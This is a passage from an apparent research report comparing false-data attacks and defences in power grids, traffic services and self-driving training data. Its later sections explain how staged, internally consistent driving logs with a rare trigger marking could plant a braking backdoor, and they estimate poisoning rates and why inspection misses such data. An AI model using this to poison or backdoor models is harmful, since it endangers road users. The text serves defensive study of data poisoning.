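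Xiao and Weng conclude that the limit comes from the surface itself and applies to any detector that scores readings by their distance from it. They also argue that an attacker can stay close to the surface without knowing the grid's line parameters. To test this, they simulated six grids with 14 to 200 junctions, using demand records from a Pittsburgh utility and adding 2% measurement noise. For each grid, they trained a neural network to learn the shape of the surface from 1,440 past sets of readings. The network had the general form of the power-flow equations built in, but not that grid's parameters.

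They then used the network to alter readings and ran two detectors on the results, the chi-square test and a learned detector. Both had thresholds that should let 95% of honest data pass.

| Relative size of the change | Altered data that passed the chi-square test | Altered data that passed the learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 | 96.3% | 97.8% |
| 1 | 95.1% | 96.9% |
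| 2 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 92.4% | 94.6% |

Neither detector was much use on a single set of readings. Even the largest changes raised the chi-square alarm rate only from 5% to 7.6%. An operator who counted alarms over 1,000 independent sets of readings might still notice the difference, since unaltered data should produce about 50 alarms, give or take 7, and the largest changes about 76. These extra alarms occur only because the network learned the surface imperfectly, and an attacker who knew the true model would cause none. Xiao and Weng's theorem that such changes can stay hidden at any size assumes that the network reproduces its training data exactly, which it can't quite do with noisy data.

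The attack also needs enough past data and access to enough readings. When Xiao and Weng cut the number of past readings from 1,440 to 144, fewer altered readings passed the chi-square test. In a separate test on the 14-junction grid, they limited how many readings the attacker could alter. The success rate fell gradually at first, then sharply once the attacker could alter too few readings.

### Detectors that learn from past readings

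The learned detector in that experiment was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs the readings from them. Engineers train it on normal data, so it reconstructs normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. The difference between the original and reconstructed readings is called the reconstruction error, and a large error triggers an alarm. This error is a kind of residual, but the network learns the surface from data instead of deriving it from circuit laws. Readings that stay on the surface are usually easy to reconstruct, so the detector has much the same weakness. It did slightly worse than the chi-square test at every size of change, probably because its learned surface was less accurate.

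By contrast, in an earlier experiment reported in *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* (Wang, Tindemans and colleagues, 2020), an autoencoder caught 93.6% of attacks that left the ordinary residual unchanged, with false alarms on 3.5% of normal readings. The simulated attacker lowered the reported demand at three neighbouring junctions by 15% and adjusted the generator and line readings to match. The false readings were physically possible but unusual, because demand at those junctions normally rose and fell with demand elsewhere.

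The two results are compatible. Circuit laws determine which readings are possible, while past data also show which are common, a much smaller set. A detector trained on past data can catch false readings that fall outside this smaller set, but those within it will still pass. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, lowering the same three demands by 10% raised the reconstruction error to 0.000753, only just above the threshold of 0.000725, so a slightly smaller change would probably have passed.

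Their simulated grid may also have been easier to learn than a real one. Each of its 99 loads was a blend of the same 32 national demand curves with 5% random variation added, so demand at one junction was a good guide to demand at the others. Road speeds are less predictable. A sudden drop to 20 km/h at noon is unusual but could be caused by a real accident, and a detector that rejects unusual readings would reject that one too.

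Engineers can also build physical knowledge into a learned detector. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks*, argue that neither attacker nor defender has much of an advantage when both learn only from the same past readings. But the defender usually knows the grid's layout, so the researchers' detector uses it to check the flows around each closed loop of lines. In simulations on four grids, it detected periods of attack that two other learned detectors missed or confused with normal variation.

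That is good evidence for using the layout, but the a = Hc result still applies. The false data in the experiment exaggerated the part of each reading that did not fit the learned model, which makes the residual larger. A change of the form Hc satisfies every loop check exactly, because the loop checks are equivalent to the conditions that the residual test already applies.

### What the attacker must know and control

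A common objection is that few attackers could do any of this to a real grid, and Liu and colleagues make the same point in the 2011 version. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and unexpected outages and is normally known only to the control centre. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators may also notice that an estimate makes no sense, even if the software accepts it.

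Attacks are easier to detect when the attacker has imperfect knowledge of the grid. Wang and colleagues simulated attackers who knew the grid's layout but had the wrong values for the lines' reactance, a property that affects how power divides between them. When the values were off by 1%, the residual test caught 3.8% of attacks. When they were off by 20%, it caught 54.8%, so nearly half the attacks still succeeded.

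Secrecy also offers limited protection if an attacker can work out the grid's parameters from the data. Du and colleagues estimated them from the small natural fluctuations in voltage and current readings, and attacks based on these estimates passed the residual test on a simulated 39-junction grid with very high probability. The attacker still had to intercept precise readings from the area under attack and alter all the affected measurements there. The defence therefore depends more on restricting access to the meters and their data than on keeping the parameters secret.

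Crowdsourced driving data has little of either protection. Everyone knows that cars in the same traffic should report similar speeds, so an attacker has no secret model to discover. Contributors own the measuring devices, and an intruder on a supplier's server may be able to alter thousands of logs at once.

The sensors in a single log are also less independent than they seem, because one contributor controls them all. GPS, the speedometer and the accelerometer seldom fail together, so comparing them is a good way to detect faults. But a contributor can use elementary physics to change all three consistently, which leaves nothing for a residual test to find. The contributor can also change the video to match, though this takes more work.

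### Changing the grid to expose old knowledge

Another defence, called moving-target defence, is to change the system faster than an attacker can learn it. In a power grid, operators can slightly adjust the reactance of the lines using devices attached to them, which changes the measurement matrix from H to a new matrix H′. An attacker who still adds Hc is using the wrong model. The false data stays hidden only if Hc also equals H′c′ for some shift c′, and otherwise it adds to the residual.

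H and H′ together must have 2n independent columns to guarantee that no old attack stays perfectly hidden. According to *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024), this requires at least twice as many meters and twice as many lines as unknowns. The 118-junction test grid has enough meters, but with 117 unknown angles it would need 234 lines and has only 186. Most real grids also fall short, so operators can usually expose only some of the possible attacks. Even when a grid meets the conditions, detection may be unreliable because the extra residual can be too small to distinguish from noise.

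Early proposals picked the changes at random, but Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, found that random changes cannot guarantee effective detection. Effective changes can be expensive because they move the grid away from its cheapest way of operating. Operators also have to consider what *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) calls hiddenness, which means the attacker cannot tell that the defence is active. An attacker who notices a change can wait and learn the new model. The survey by Lakshminarayana and colleagues cites an estimate that changing the settings every few hours is often enough to keep the attacker's knowledge out of date.

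That may not be true if the changes follow a pattern. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, point out that most methods choose one best change for each operating condition, so similar days bring similar changes, which an attacker can learn. They trained a model to generate many different changes, all reasonably cheap and effective. On grids with 118 and 300 junctions, it scored higher than existing methods on a combined measure of detection and cost, and took about a tenth of the computing time.

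A company collecting driving logs probably could not do the same, because it cannot adjust the relation between a car's speed and its position. The closest equivalent is another method in the survey, in which the operator keeps changing which meters the software uses. This can catch an attacker who alters only the meters they expect the software to use. It does not help when all the false readings are consistent with each other. If all three speed sources are 15 km/h too high, any two of them will still agree.

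### Guarding some of the meters

The most dependable defence is to protect some meters so that the attacker cannot alter them. The entries of a for those meters must then be zero, which restricts the shifts the attacker can choose. If the protected meters alone are enough to determine every unknown, the only remaining shift is c = 0, so no perfectly hidden attack exists. This requires at least as many protected meters as unknowns.

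Sanjab, Saad and Başar (2018), in *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks*, analysed hidden attacks on a 14-junction grid with 17 meters and 13 unknowns. The smallest hidden attack altered only two meters. With three well-chosen meters guarded, an attacker had to alter at least three others to stay hidden. Ruling out all hidden attacks required guarding 13 of the 17 meters. The calculation needs only the layout of the grid and the positions of the meters, not precise line parameters.

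Partial protection is therefore cheap, but it depends on an assumption about how many meters the attacker can reach. Full protection avoids that assumption but costs far more. Both depend on the guarded meters being secure, which even expensive meters may not be. Lakshminarayana and colleagues warn in their survey that units which take precisely synchronised readings across the grid may still be vulnerable to false GPS signals.

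A stretch of road is easier to protect than a grid in one respect, because it has only one unknown speed and so one guarded loop detector is enough to rule out a perfectly hidden attack. The software must also treat the detector as trusted. In the example where the loop detector reports 60 and both probes report 75, the standard procedure removes the loop detector however well the road authority guards it. If the software is instructed never to remove the detector, it removes the two probes instead and returns the correct speed.

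Without a guarded detector, the software works only if honest sources outnumber dishonest ones. This requirement hinders an attacker who has to compromise meters one by one, but it offers much less protection on a network where one person can easily open extra accounts.

A guarded detector protects only the stretch of road it is on. Each stretch has its own unknown speed, so full protection needs a guarded detector on every stretch, unless a model of how traffic moves can link the speeds on adjacent stretches.

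## Checking probe vehicles against roadside sensors and traffic physics

A traffic model can link adjacent stretches of road because cars leaving one enter the next. If one detector counts 53 cars a minute entering a stretch and another counts 53 leaving it, the number of cars in between stays the same, whatever the phones there report. Traffic engineers use this principle to estimate speeds where they have no detectors, and several research groups have used it to look for false reports from probe vehicles.

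### How one stretch of road constrains the next

Traffic models divide a road into sectors. Let ρ be the density of a sector in vehicles per kilometre, L its length, and q the flow across each end in vehicles per hour. After a short time T, the density is

ρ(t + T) = ρ(t) + (T/L) × (q_in − q_out)

This is conservation of vehicles: a car that has entered and has not left is still there. Ramps add similar terms. The flow equals density times speed, q = ρv, so the model also needs a relation between density and speed. Drivers slow down as the gaps between cars shrink. In the simplest version, which Bruce Greenshields proposed in the 1930s, speed falls along a straight line:

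v = v_free × (1 − ρ/ρ_jam)

Here v_free is the speed on an empty road and ρ_jam is the density at which traffic stops. On a two-lane carriageway, these might be 100 km/h and 200 vehicles per kilometre. At a density of 40 vehicles per kilometre, cars travel at 80 km/h and the flow is 3,200 vehicles an hour, or about 53 a minute. At a density of 160, they travel at 20 km/h and the flow is again 3,200 an hour. A count at one point therefore cannot distinguish free traffic from a jam, but counts at two points can show whether a jam is forming between them.

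Suppose traffic on 2 km of this road is moving at 80 km/h when the phones there start reporting 20 km/h. A real jam at that speed would need 240 more vehicles on the stretch, which would take at least four and a half minutes to arrive at 53 cars a minute, even if no car left. If the detectors at both ends keep counting 53 cars a minute, the jam cannot have formed, however many phones report it.

Engineers can combine the two traffic relations with measurements using the Kalman filter described earlier. The state is now the density in each sector, and the relations supply the forecast. The relation between flow and density is curved, so the software approximates it with a straight line near the current estimate, which makes this an extended Kalman filter. The software then corrects the forecast using detector readings and the average speed of the probe vehicles in each sector.

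The correction lets an attacker shift the estimate somewhat without raising an alarm. Suppose the forecast for a sector with no detector is 80 km/h, with a standard deviation of 10. The filter assumes that the average of the sector's many phone reports has a standard deviation of only 2, so it gives that average 96% of the weight. If false reports of a jam pull the average down to 20 km/h, the innovation is 5.9 standard deviations and the software raises an alarm. If false reports pull it down only to 65 km/h, the innovation is just 1.5 standard deviations, because the forecast is so uncertain. The reports pass, and the estimate falls to 65.6 km/h.

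*Sybil Attack Resilient Traffic Networks* (Shoukry, Mishra and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter that forecasts traffic using only loop-detector data, so that false probe reports cannot distort the forecast. The filter's estimates get worse in sectors further from a loop.

### Fewer and rougher checks than in a power grid

Grid software relies on two kinds of physical law: power flows must balance at each junction, and the voltages determine how power divides between the lines. In the simplified model of the 118-junction test grid, 117 voltage angles therefore fix the flows on all 186 lines. Traffic also balances at junctions, but no comparably exact law determines how it divides, because drivers choose their routes.

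This difference affects how many sensors a city would need. Yu, Thorpe and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing*, use a standard model of Anaheim, California, with 416 nodes and 914 one-way links. Even if no trip began or ended inside the network, conservation of flow would give at most 416 equations for the 914 flows. The city would have to count cars on at least 498 links just to determine every flow, with no counts left over for checking. A typical power grid has about two readings per unknown.

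Yu and colleagues assume that the city can observe only a few areas, for example because its surveillance drones have limited flight time. Their method picks the areas where observations best distinguish attacks that call for different routing, and ignores differences that would not change the routes. The planner must list the possible kinds of attack in advance, with a probability distribution for each.

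Probe vehicles can supply the missing redundancy on busy roads, but they are also the source under suspicion.

Traffic measurements are less accurate too, and some of their errors accumulate. If the exit detector on the 2 km stretch misses one car in a hundred, the software will count 32 extra cars after an hour. That raises the estimated density by 16 vehicles per kilometre and lowers the estimated speed by 8 km/h. After a day, the extra cars would outnumber the 400 that the stretch can hold, so the filter must keep using measured speeds to correct its estimate. The hourly error of 32 cars is small compared with the 240 cars of a sudden fake jam, but it could hide a false slowdown that develops over an hour.

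Models of individual drivers are also imprecise. Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, use Newell's car-following model, which assumes that each driver copies the car in front after a delay. The distance between the two cars is v × τ + d, where v is their speed, τ is the driver's reaction time and d is the distance the driver keeps when stopped. Typical values are 1.0 to 1.7 seconds for τ and 6.0 to 9.6 metres for d, so at 54 km/h the normal distance is anything from 21 to 35 metres. An engineer predicting where the next car should be has to allow for this whole range, whereas the reactance of a power line can be looked up.

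### Fake jams on Waze and Google Maps

Researchers and an artist have shown that false reports can fool real traffic services. In 2014, Shir Yadid and Meital Ben-Sinai, two software engineering students at the Technion in Israel, built a system that made the navigation app Waze report traffic jams that did not exist (Technion, 2014). Their system automatically created fictitious users. The simulated jam lasted for hours and led Waze users to leave their planned routes, according to Gravé-Lazi's *Technion students find way to hack Waze, create fake traffic jams*.

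An artist in Berlin used 99 phones and a handcart to make Google Maps show a traffic jam. Sun, Luo and Chen mention this in *Online transportation network cyber-attack detection based on stationary sensor data* (2023), citing a 2020 CNN report.

The Berlin stunt is harder to detect by comparing phones with one another. The phones were real, and their reported positions and low speeds were presumably accurate. The error was assuming that they were in cars. Each phone's GPS would have agreed with its accelerometer and with the other 98 phones. But a loop detector under the street would not have registered a queue of 99 cars.

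Drivers can also shorten their own trips by faking congestion. Sun and colleagues simulated traffic in Chattanooga, Tennessee, with 1% of travellers inflating the displayed travel times on their own routes to keep other people off them. Attackers saved an average of 2.8 minutes when they added 100% to a link's true travel time, and 3.9 minutes when they added 300%. At 300%, everyone else lost an average of 2.9 minutes. The attack saved less time when more travellers used it. At 100%, the average saving fell to 0.3 minutes when 5% of travellers were attackers.

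### False data that passes for ordinary traffic

An attacker may need a much smaller error than a fake jam. In *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked a method that uses phone data to estimate the queue at a traffic light. Each phone reports when its car arrived upstream and how long the car took to get through the junction. Cars that join the queue later usually wait less, so within one signal cycle the delay decreases roughly linearly with arrival time. The method fits a line to the delays by least squares and infers the queue length from the point where the delay would reach zero.

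The simulated attacker changed some of the points slightly, but had to keep the altered cars a normal distance from their neighbours and let the queue clear at a plausible rate. Cars at the head and tail of the queue had the most influence on the estimate, much like the leverage points described earlier.

Wang and colleagues then tried three defences meant to withstand bad points. Huber regression reduces the influence of large residuals, RANSAC fits lines to random subsets and looks for the one that fits the most points, and TRIM repeatedly refits the line to the points with the smallest residuals. None effectively identified the altered data or corrected the estimate. In a simulation that used the estimates to control the lights at a junction, the attack increased total delay by 8% in medium traffic and 15% in heavy traffic. It had no effect in light traffic, when no queue formed.

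That attack was false data injection, but the same researchers also poisoned a model during training. The model separated cars from trucks by how much their acceleration and deceleration varied, relying mainly on acceleration. Slight changes to six training points made it weight acceleration and deceleration equally. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data did not detect the poisoned points this method produced.

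The detectors did catch a rival attack that used points far from the clean data. When both attacks added new points instead of changing old ones, the rival needed four and the stealthier attack needed nine. The detectors therefore made the attacker use more points, though not many more.

*Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a model closer to automated driving, which predicted whether a car would change lanes from its sideways speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The data came from cars on the US-101 motorway in California, recorded every tenth of a second. In the original model, the gap had nearly twice the weight of sideways speed. After the attacker slightly changed four data points, within physical limits on speed and distance, the two weights were equal.

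In both studies the attacker knew the model and its training data completely. The models were very simple, with two inputs and a straight boundary whose position depends only on the points near it. Four clips would probably not change a neural network trained on millions of them so much. The 2025 proof that the attack reaches its target also assumes that the training data determine a single best model, which is often untrue of neural networks. These experiments are good evidence that harmful changes need not look like outliers, but weak evidence about how many driving logs a poisoner would need.

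*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar problem in neural networks that forecast traffic. The attack altered readings from a few roadside sensors to resemble real congestion, spreading smoothly along the road and changing gradually over time. Forecast errors on the targeted roads grew several-fold, but the average error across the network barely changed, so an operator who monitored only the average would have missed the attack.

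Zhang's defence compares each sensor's readings with those from sensors upstream and downstream and looks for implausibly abrupt changes. It passes a suspicion score to the forecasting model as an extra input instead of replacing the suspect reading, because the neighbouring readings might be false too. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, it outperformed the best defence that only trained the model on examples of attacks. An attacker who knew about the detector could still exploit it in a minority of cases.

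### Keeping the cars that best match the loops

*Detecting Switching Attacks On Traffic Flow Regulation For Changing Driving Patterns* lists two methods researchers have used to look for false probe reports. One searches for inconsistent reports with mixed-integer programming, and the other uses a statistical model to find vehicles subtly distorting the traffic density.

Shoukry and colleagues offer a more direct way to deal with false reports that agree with each other. Their method assumes that cars can detect their neighbours with radar, lidar or cameras. Each car reports its own position and speed, as well as the presence and speed of the cars around it. A dishonest car is real but reports false information. It may also report nearby Sybil vehicles, which don't exist. These can report more Sybil vehicles, so one real car can create a long chain of fake vehicles that support its false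 reports.

Some defences in social networks look for fake accounts that are connected mainly to one another. That does not work well on a road, because honest drivers can see the dishonest car and report it, which connects the fake group to the honest one. Shoukry and colleagues instead proceed as follows:

1. They sort the cars into sectors by reported position.
2. They compare every pair of cars in a sector. If two cars report each other and their speeds match, both may be honest. If car A reports car B but B does not report A, they cannot both be honest, though the software does not know which one to distrust.
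3. A logic solver lists every group of cars that could all be honest under these rules.
4. The software compares each group's average speed with the rough estimate from the loops. It squares the difference, averages the result over a period of time, and keeps the group with the smallest value.
5. It uses the average speed that this group reports as the final estimate.

Suppose five honest cars in a sector report 80 km/h, twelve Sybil vehicles report 20, and the estimate from the loops is 72. The squared difference from the loop estimate is 64 for the honest group and 2,704 for the Sybil group, so the software keeps the honest group even though it is outnumbered. The loops only have to be accurate enough for the software to choose the right group, and the final estimate of 80 km/h is better than the loops alone could provide.

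Loop detectors may not be accurate enough when the false speed is closer to the true one. If the true speed is 80 and the loops measure 72, a false group reporting any speed between 64 and 80 is closer to the loop reading than the honest group is. A check that trusts the closer group would therefore accept twelve Sybil vehicles reporting 70 over the honest vehicles.

Shoukry and colleagues prove that their method selects a group at least as close to the truth, on average, as all the honest cars together. The proof allows for very noisy loops but assumes that their errors average zero. Such noise adds the same amount to every group's expected score, so it favours none of them, and averaging over a longer period makes a wrong choice less likely. A persistent error does favour one group, and far from a loop, a wrong assumption about a ramp or about how drivers behave could easily bias the estimate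 for a whole rush hour.

The rule about pairs is also strict. If a truck blocks the view in one direction, one honest car could report another without being reported in return, and the software would then treat at least one of them as false.

Checking every combination of labels becomes impractical as the number of cars grows. Each car is either honest or not and either Sybil or not, so 20 cars allow about a trillion combinations before the solver applies its rules. A simpler version uses one label per car and takes a majority vote on speed within each group, which reduces the number to about a million. A few trusted cars, such as police cars with tamper-proof equipment, narrow the search further because the solver can ignore any group that contradicts them. In the tests, trusting 1% to 5% of the cars greatly reduced the number of groups, mainly in the simpler version.

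The tests simulated traffic in Bologna, using data on more than 22,000 vehicles between 8 and 9 in the morning. The attacker tried to make a clear motorway look congested so that the routing system would send cars onto side roads.

When Sybil vehicles made up 30% of the reported cars, the unprotected system sent some drivers onto the side roads and travel times rose. At 80%, it sent all the added cars there, and the average trip took almost an hour. The full method still kept most trips to a few minutes at 80%, with a few lapses, while the simpler version did noticeably worse.

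Noisier loop data reduced accuracy only slightly, and larger errors in the false reports did little additional damage. Replacing cars that sent accurate reports with cars that sent false ones reduced accuracy more, because it left fewer good reports to average. The results are encouraging for defending against fake jams, but both the cars and the attacks were simulated, and the attacker could not read or alter the loop data.

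### Checking cars beyond the range of a camera

A traffic light that uses reports from connected vehicles faces a smaller version of the same problem. Cars broadcast their position and speed by radio, and the controller gives more green time to lanes with longer queues. Shen and colleagues studied attacks on I-SIG, a US system of this kind. In one, the attacker's own car falsely reports that it has stopped far from the junction. When many cars have no radio, I-SIG estimates that a queue of them stretches back to that point and gives the lane too much green time.

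Cameras at the junction could reveal the false report, but Shen and colleagues assumed a camera range of 91 metres, while radio messages typically travel more than 300. Their detector therefore starts with the cars in camera range and works outwards, using Newell's model to predict where each following car should be. It scores each car by the difference between its predicted and reported positions. When a car without a radio enters the camera's view, the detector also infers where that car was a few seconds earlier.

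This first step always ranked the false car among the five most suspicious cars, and ranked it first about 90% of the time. It sometimes ranked an honest car higher, mainly because Newell's model does not cover lane changes.

The detector then recalculates the signal plan without each of the five cars. If leaving one out reduces total delay by more than a set percentage, the detector labels it false. The share of attacks caught depended on how many cars had radios and how many false alarms the operator would accept:

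| Cars with radios | Caught with 7% false alarms | Caught with 5% false alarms | Caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% | 99.1% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 78.5% |
| 25% | 95.4% | 85.6% | 69.6% |

The first row is for a different attack, in which the car reports a low speed so that the controller predicts a late arrival. All the results come from a simulator, though the layout and traffic volumes match a real junction. False alarms are given as a share of the times the controller made a plan, which doesn't show how many a company screening driving logs could tolerate.

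Camera errors made little difference, even at three times their normal size, because a false position usually had to be more than 18 metres from the predicted one to cause much delay. The main cause of false alarms was unusual driving that had been reported truthfully. For example, a car might stop in an empty lane while waiting to cut into the queue beside it, and I-SIG would then wrongly infer a queue behind it. Removing that car's data improved the signal plan, even though the data were genuine.

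Recalculating the plan works well because I-SIG already measures the harm the attacker wants to cause. A developer could in principle check a suspicious driving log the same way, by retraining the model without it and testing whether the model drives better. But each check would require another round of training, and if the attacker had planted a backdoor, the developer probably wouldn't know which behaviour to test.

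### Comparing two estimates of the same queue

The clearest evidence for using roadside data comes from another study of queues at traffic lights. In *Infrastructure-enabled Defense Methods against Data Poisoning Attacks on Traffic State Estimation*, Wang, Wang and Ban estimate queue length twice, once from phones and once from wired loops and the signal controller. They then use an isolation forest, a standard algorithm for finding outliers, to find signal cycles in which the two estimates differ in an unusual way.

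| Result | Simulated traffic | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked cycles detected | 96% | 95% |
| Average queue error before correction | 26% | 54% |
| Average queue error after correction | 4% | 8% |
| Altered vehicles identified | 92% | 74% |

The recorded traffic came from real vehicles, but the researchers added the attacks themselves. Huber regression, RANSAC and TRIM again failed to protect the estimate, and their errors grew as the attacker made more changes. With the loops, the error stayed within 8%.

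An isolation forest was also one of the two detectors that missed the poisoned points in the 2024 experiment on cars and trucks. The tasks were different, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that the second source of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods* (Wang, 2023) similarly reports that an isolation forest could detect several kinds of stealthy GPS spoofing when it had secure roadside data.

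Finding the altered vehicles was harder than finding the attacked cycles. The loops could show that the phones' estimate was wrong, but each phone's error was small enough to look like noise. In the recorded traffic, the method missed about a quarter of the altered vehicles. Checking the same vehicles at a second junction increased the share it found by about 30%. Identifying the altered vehicles matters for training data because a developer has to decide which driving logs to reject, whereas a traffic service can just correct its queue estimate.

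Sun and colleagues' detector looks for the effect of a fake jam on real traffic, as drivers avoid roads that their apps show as congested. It does not examine probe reports. The researchers trained a neural network on 70 days of simulated normal traffic, using flows and speeds from 50 road links at five-minute intervals. In tests, it had an average F1 score of about 96%, and in one typical run it raised false alarms in 1.4% of normal periods.

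This detector can alert an operator to a problem in the network but cannot identify which phone is responsible. The tests also labelled every period as either normal or attacked, so they do not show how often a crash or a closed road would set it off. The equivalent for training data would be to wait until the finished model drives badly on real roads, which is too late to screen the data.

### What roadside sensors can confirm about a driving log

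These defences use different data and answer different questions.

| Defence | Trusted source | What it compares | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoukry and colleagues | Loops and a traffic model | Average speed in a sector | A group of cars to believe |
| Shen and colleagues | Cameras at a junction | Each car's position and speed | A suspicious car |
| Wang and colleagues | Loops and signal controllers | Length of a queue | Attacked cycles and, less reliably, vehicles |
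| Sun and colleagues | Sensors on 50 road links | Flow and speed against normal patterns | An attack somewhere in the network |

All four need trusted sensors close enough to be informative, but developers collect driving logs from many countries and from residential streets that have no detectors. Even a wired loop may not be fully trustworthy. Zhang cites research showing that someone can create or hide a vehicle detection by directing electromagnetic signals at the loop. But that attacker would have to interfere with the right loops at the right moments, which is much harder than editing a file at home.

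Because developers can hold a log for weeks, they could ask a road authority for its records of the same trip. If those records show when each vehicle crossed a loop, an invented trip has to match those times to pass the check.

But a single loop on a busy road is weak evidence. With 3,200 cars an hour arriving at random, there is an 83% chance that some car crossed within one second of any crossing time the log gives. If the invented trip passes ten such loops, the chance of a match at all ten falls to about 16%. On a road with 60 cars an hour, a false crossing time would match only about 3% of the time, but loops are least common on quiet roads.

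Many archives store only averages, which reveal even less about one car. If traffic averaged 100 km/h over five minutes, a log showing 90 km/h could be false or come from a slower driver.

Shoukry and colleagues' method also needs vehicles to report seeing one another. If one car in a thousand uploads driving logs, a contributor with ten cars in view has about a 1% chance of seeing another contributor. The chance would be higher for a large fleet on a few busy roads, but on most roads the developer would have no second log to compare.

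Finally, the log and the roadside sensor must measure the same thing. A loop can help confirm that a vehicle was at a certain place at a certain time, and a pair of loops can measure its speed, but not the sideways speed that the lane-change model used. Cameras can measure it, but Shen and colleagues cite an average speed error of 1.47 metres per second, about twice the 0.7 metres per second that a car averages when it moves 3.5 metres sideways in five seconds.

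Loop detectors don't record steering angle, pedal pressure or dashcam video. Someone could drive a real route, remove a stop sign from the video and upload the result, and the log's position and speed would still match the readings from every loop along the way. A roadside camera might show the missing sign, but finding the contradiction would require comparing images instead of speeds.

A staged drive does not even require altered video. In the earlier example of the accomplice's van, the car really does slow down at the place and time in the log. The loops record the slower speed, the cars behind brake as the car-following model predicts, and other contributors' logs show the same event. More roadside sensors would only add evidence that the log is accurate.

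## Poisoned driving data that contains no inconsistency

Suppose the driver in the staged drive slows from 80 to 50 km/h in three seconds behind the accomplice's van, which has a particular marking. The accelerometer measures a deceleration of about 2.8 m/s², the GPS position advances by about 54 metres, and the video shows the van getting closer. These measurements are all correct, so the residuals contain only ordinary noise.

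This log could do a lot of damage in a training set even though it contains no inconsistency. It would do little damage in a traffic estimate.

### How a correct record can mislead a model

A traffic service estimates one number, such as the speed on a stretch of road, and its error is the difference between that number and the true value. A correct reading normally moves the estimate closer to the true value. An attacker therefore has to supply either a wrong value or a correct value for the wrong thing. The artist in Berlin did the latter, using phones that were not in cars.

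A driving model has to learn how drivers act in each situation from a sample of their decisions, and a sample can mislead even if every item in it is accurate. Similarly, a pollster who interviews only one party's members may forecast the wrong winner even if they all answer honestly.

Suppose a training set of a million clips includes 20 in which the car is behind a van with the marking, and the driver brakes hard in one of them. A model that minimises its average prediction error, and can recognise the marking, will give hard braking a probability of about 5% in that situation. If the attacker adds 180 staged clips in which the driver brakes hard behind such a van, which is less than 0.02% of the data, the proportion of these clips with hard braking rises to 181 out of 200, or about 90%.

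This works because the marking is rare. If the attacker used plain white vans instead, and honest contributors had already supplied 20,000 clips of such vans, 1,000 of them showing hard braking, the staged clips would raise the proportion with hard braking only from 5% to 5.8%. Neural networks do not keep a separate count for each kind of van, so the number of clips needed in practice could be quite different.

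Computer vision researchers distinguish dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker gives an example a false label, such as labelling a picture of a stop sign as a speed limit sign, from clean-label poisoning, in which the labels are correct. Simple label checks are not enough against clean-label attacks, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). The label in a driving log is usually what the driver did next. In a staged drive, that label is correct and so is everything else in the log. The experiments below all used falsified data, so they are only indirect evidence about staged drives.

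### Early attacks on path prediction

Self-driving software predicts where nearby vehicles will go so it can plan around them. Two groups showed in 2023 that poisoning a modest share of the training data can plant a backdoor in the models that make these predictions.

In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) poisoned Autobot, a model trained on nuScenes, a public dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. The trigger was a car braking at a set position near the target vehicle, whose path the model was predicting. The model was taught to respond by predicting that the target would brake or turn right. With 5% of the training scenes poisoned, the average error on ordinary scenes rose by less than a metre from 3.5 metres. When the trigger appeared, the predictions were on average 6.7 metres from the target's real path for the braking response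 and 4.6 metres for the turn. The trigger could work even when the braking car was behind the target, where it should have had little influence.

A trigger based on position alone was much harder to plant. Many honest scenes already had a car about 25 metres ahead or behind with no unusual response, and they counteracted the poisoned scenes just as the honest clips of white vans would. The model learned this kind of trigger only at a poisoning rate of 30%, and its error on ordinary scenes then rose to 3.9 metres.

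Messaoud and colleagues also tried some defences. A check for paths that leave the road helped against the planted right turn. Such paths made up 5% of clean data, 9% at a 10% poisoning rate, and about 17% at a 30% rate. The check did not help against planted braking, because a car that brakes stays on the road. Hiding parts of the recorded paths during training weakened the backdoor but did not reliably remove it.

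Another defence grouped similar paths together so that people could inspect a few from each group. Messaoud and colleagues calculated that inspecting fewer than 200 of 9,041 scenes would give a 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned path, even at a poisoning rate of 5%. But at that rate, inspecting 90 random scenes would give the same chance, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 1%. Grouping could help a person notice a pattern, and it would save more work at lower rates if it gathered most of the poisoned paths into one group. If 180 clips in a million were staged, a person would have to inspect more than 25,000 random clips for a 99% chance of seeing one, and would still have to recognise that the braking was staged.

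Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) poisoned 5% of the training data for six prediction models in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, using nuScenes and another public dataset, Argoverse. They kept the altered paths within the limits of a bicycle model, a simplified description of how a vehicle steers, so that a real car could have driven them. They also redrew the lanes on the map so that the false path appeared to follow the road. An off-road check using the redrawn map would find nothing wrong, but an independent map of the same road could reveal the change.

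Pourkeshavarz and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it increased the average prediction error by more than a metre compared with a clean model. The attack succeeded in 74% to 91% of triggered scenes, depending on the model. Without the trigger, the most accurate model on Argoverse was at most half a metre worse than its clean version in about 95% of scenes, but for another model the figure fell to 73% in one test. As a defence, they limited the influence of unusual examples during training and added noise. This lowered the success rate only from 91% to 89% on one model and from 79% to 74% on another.

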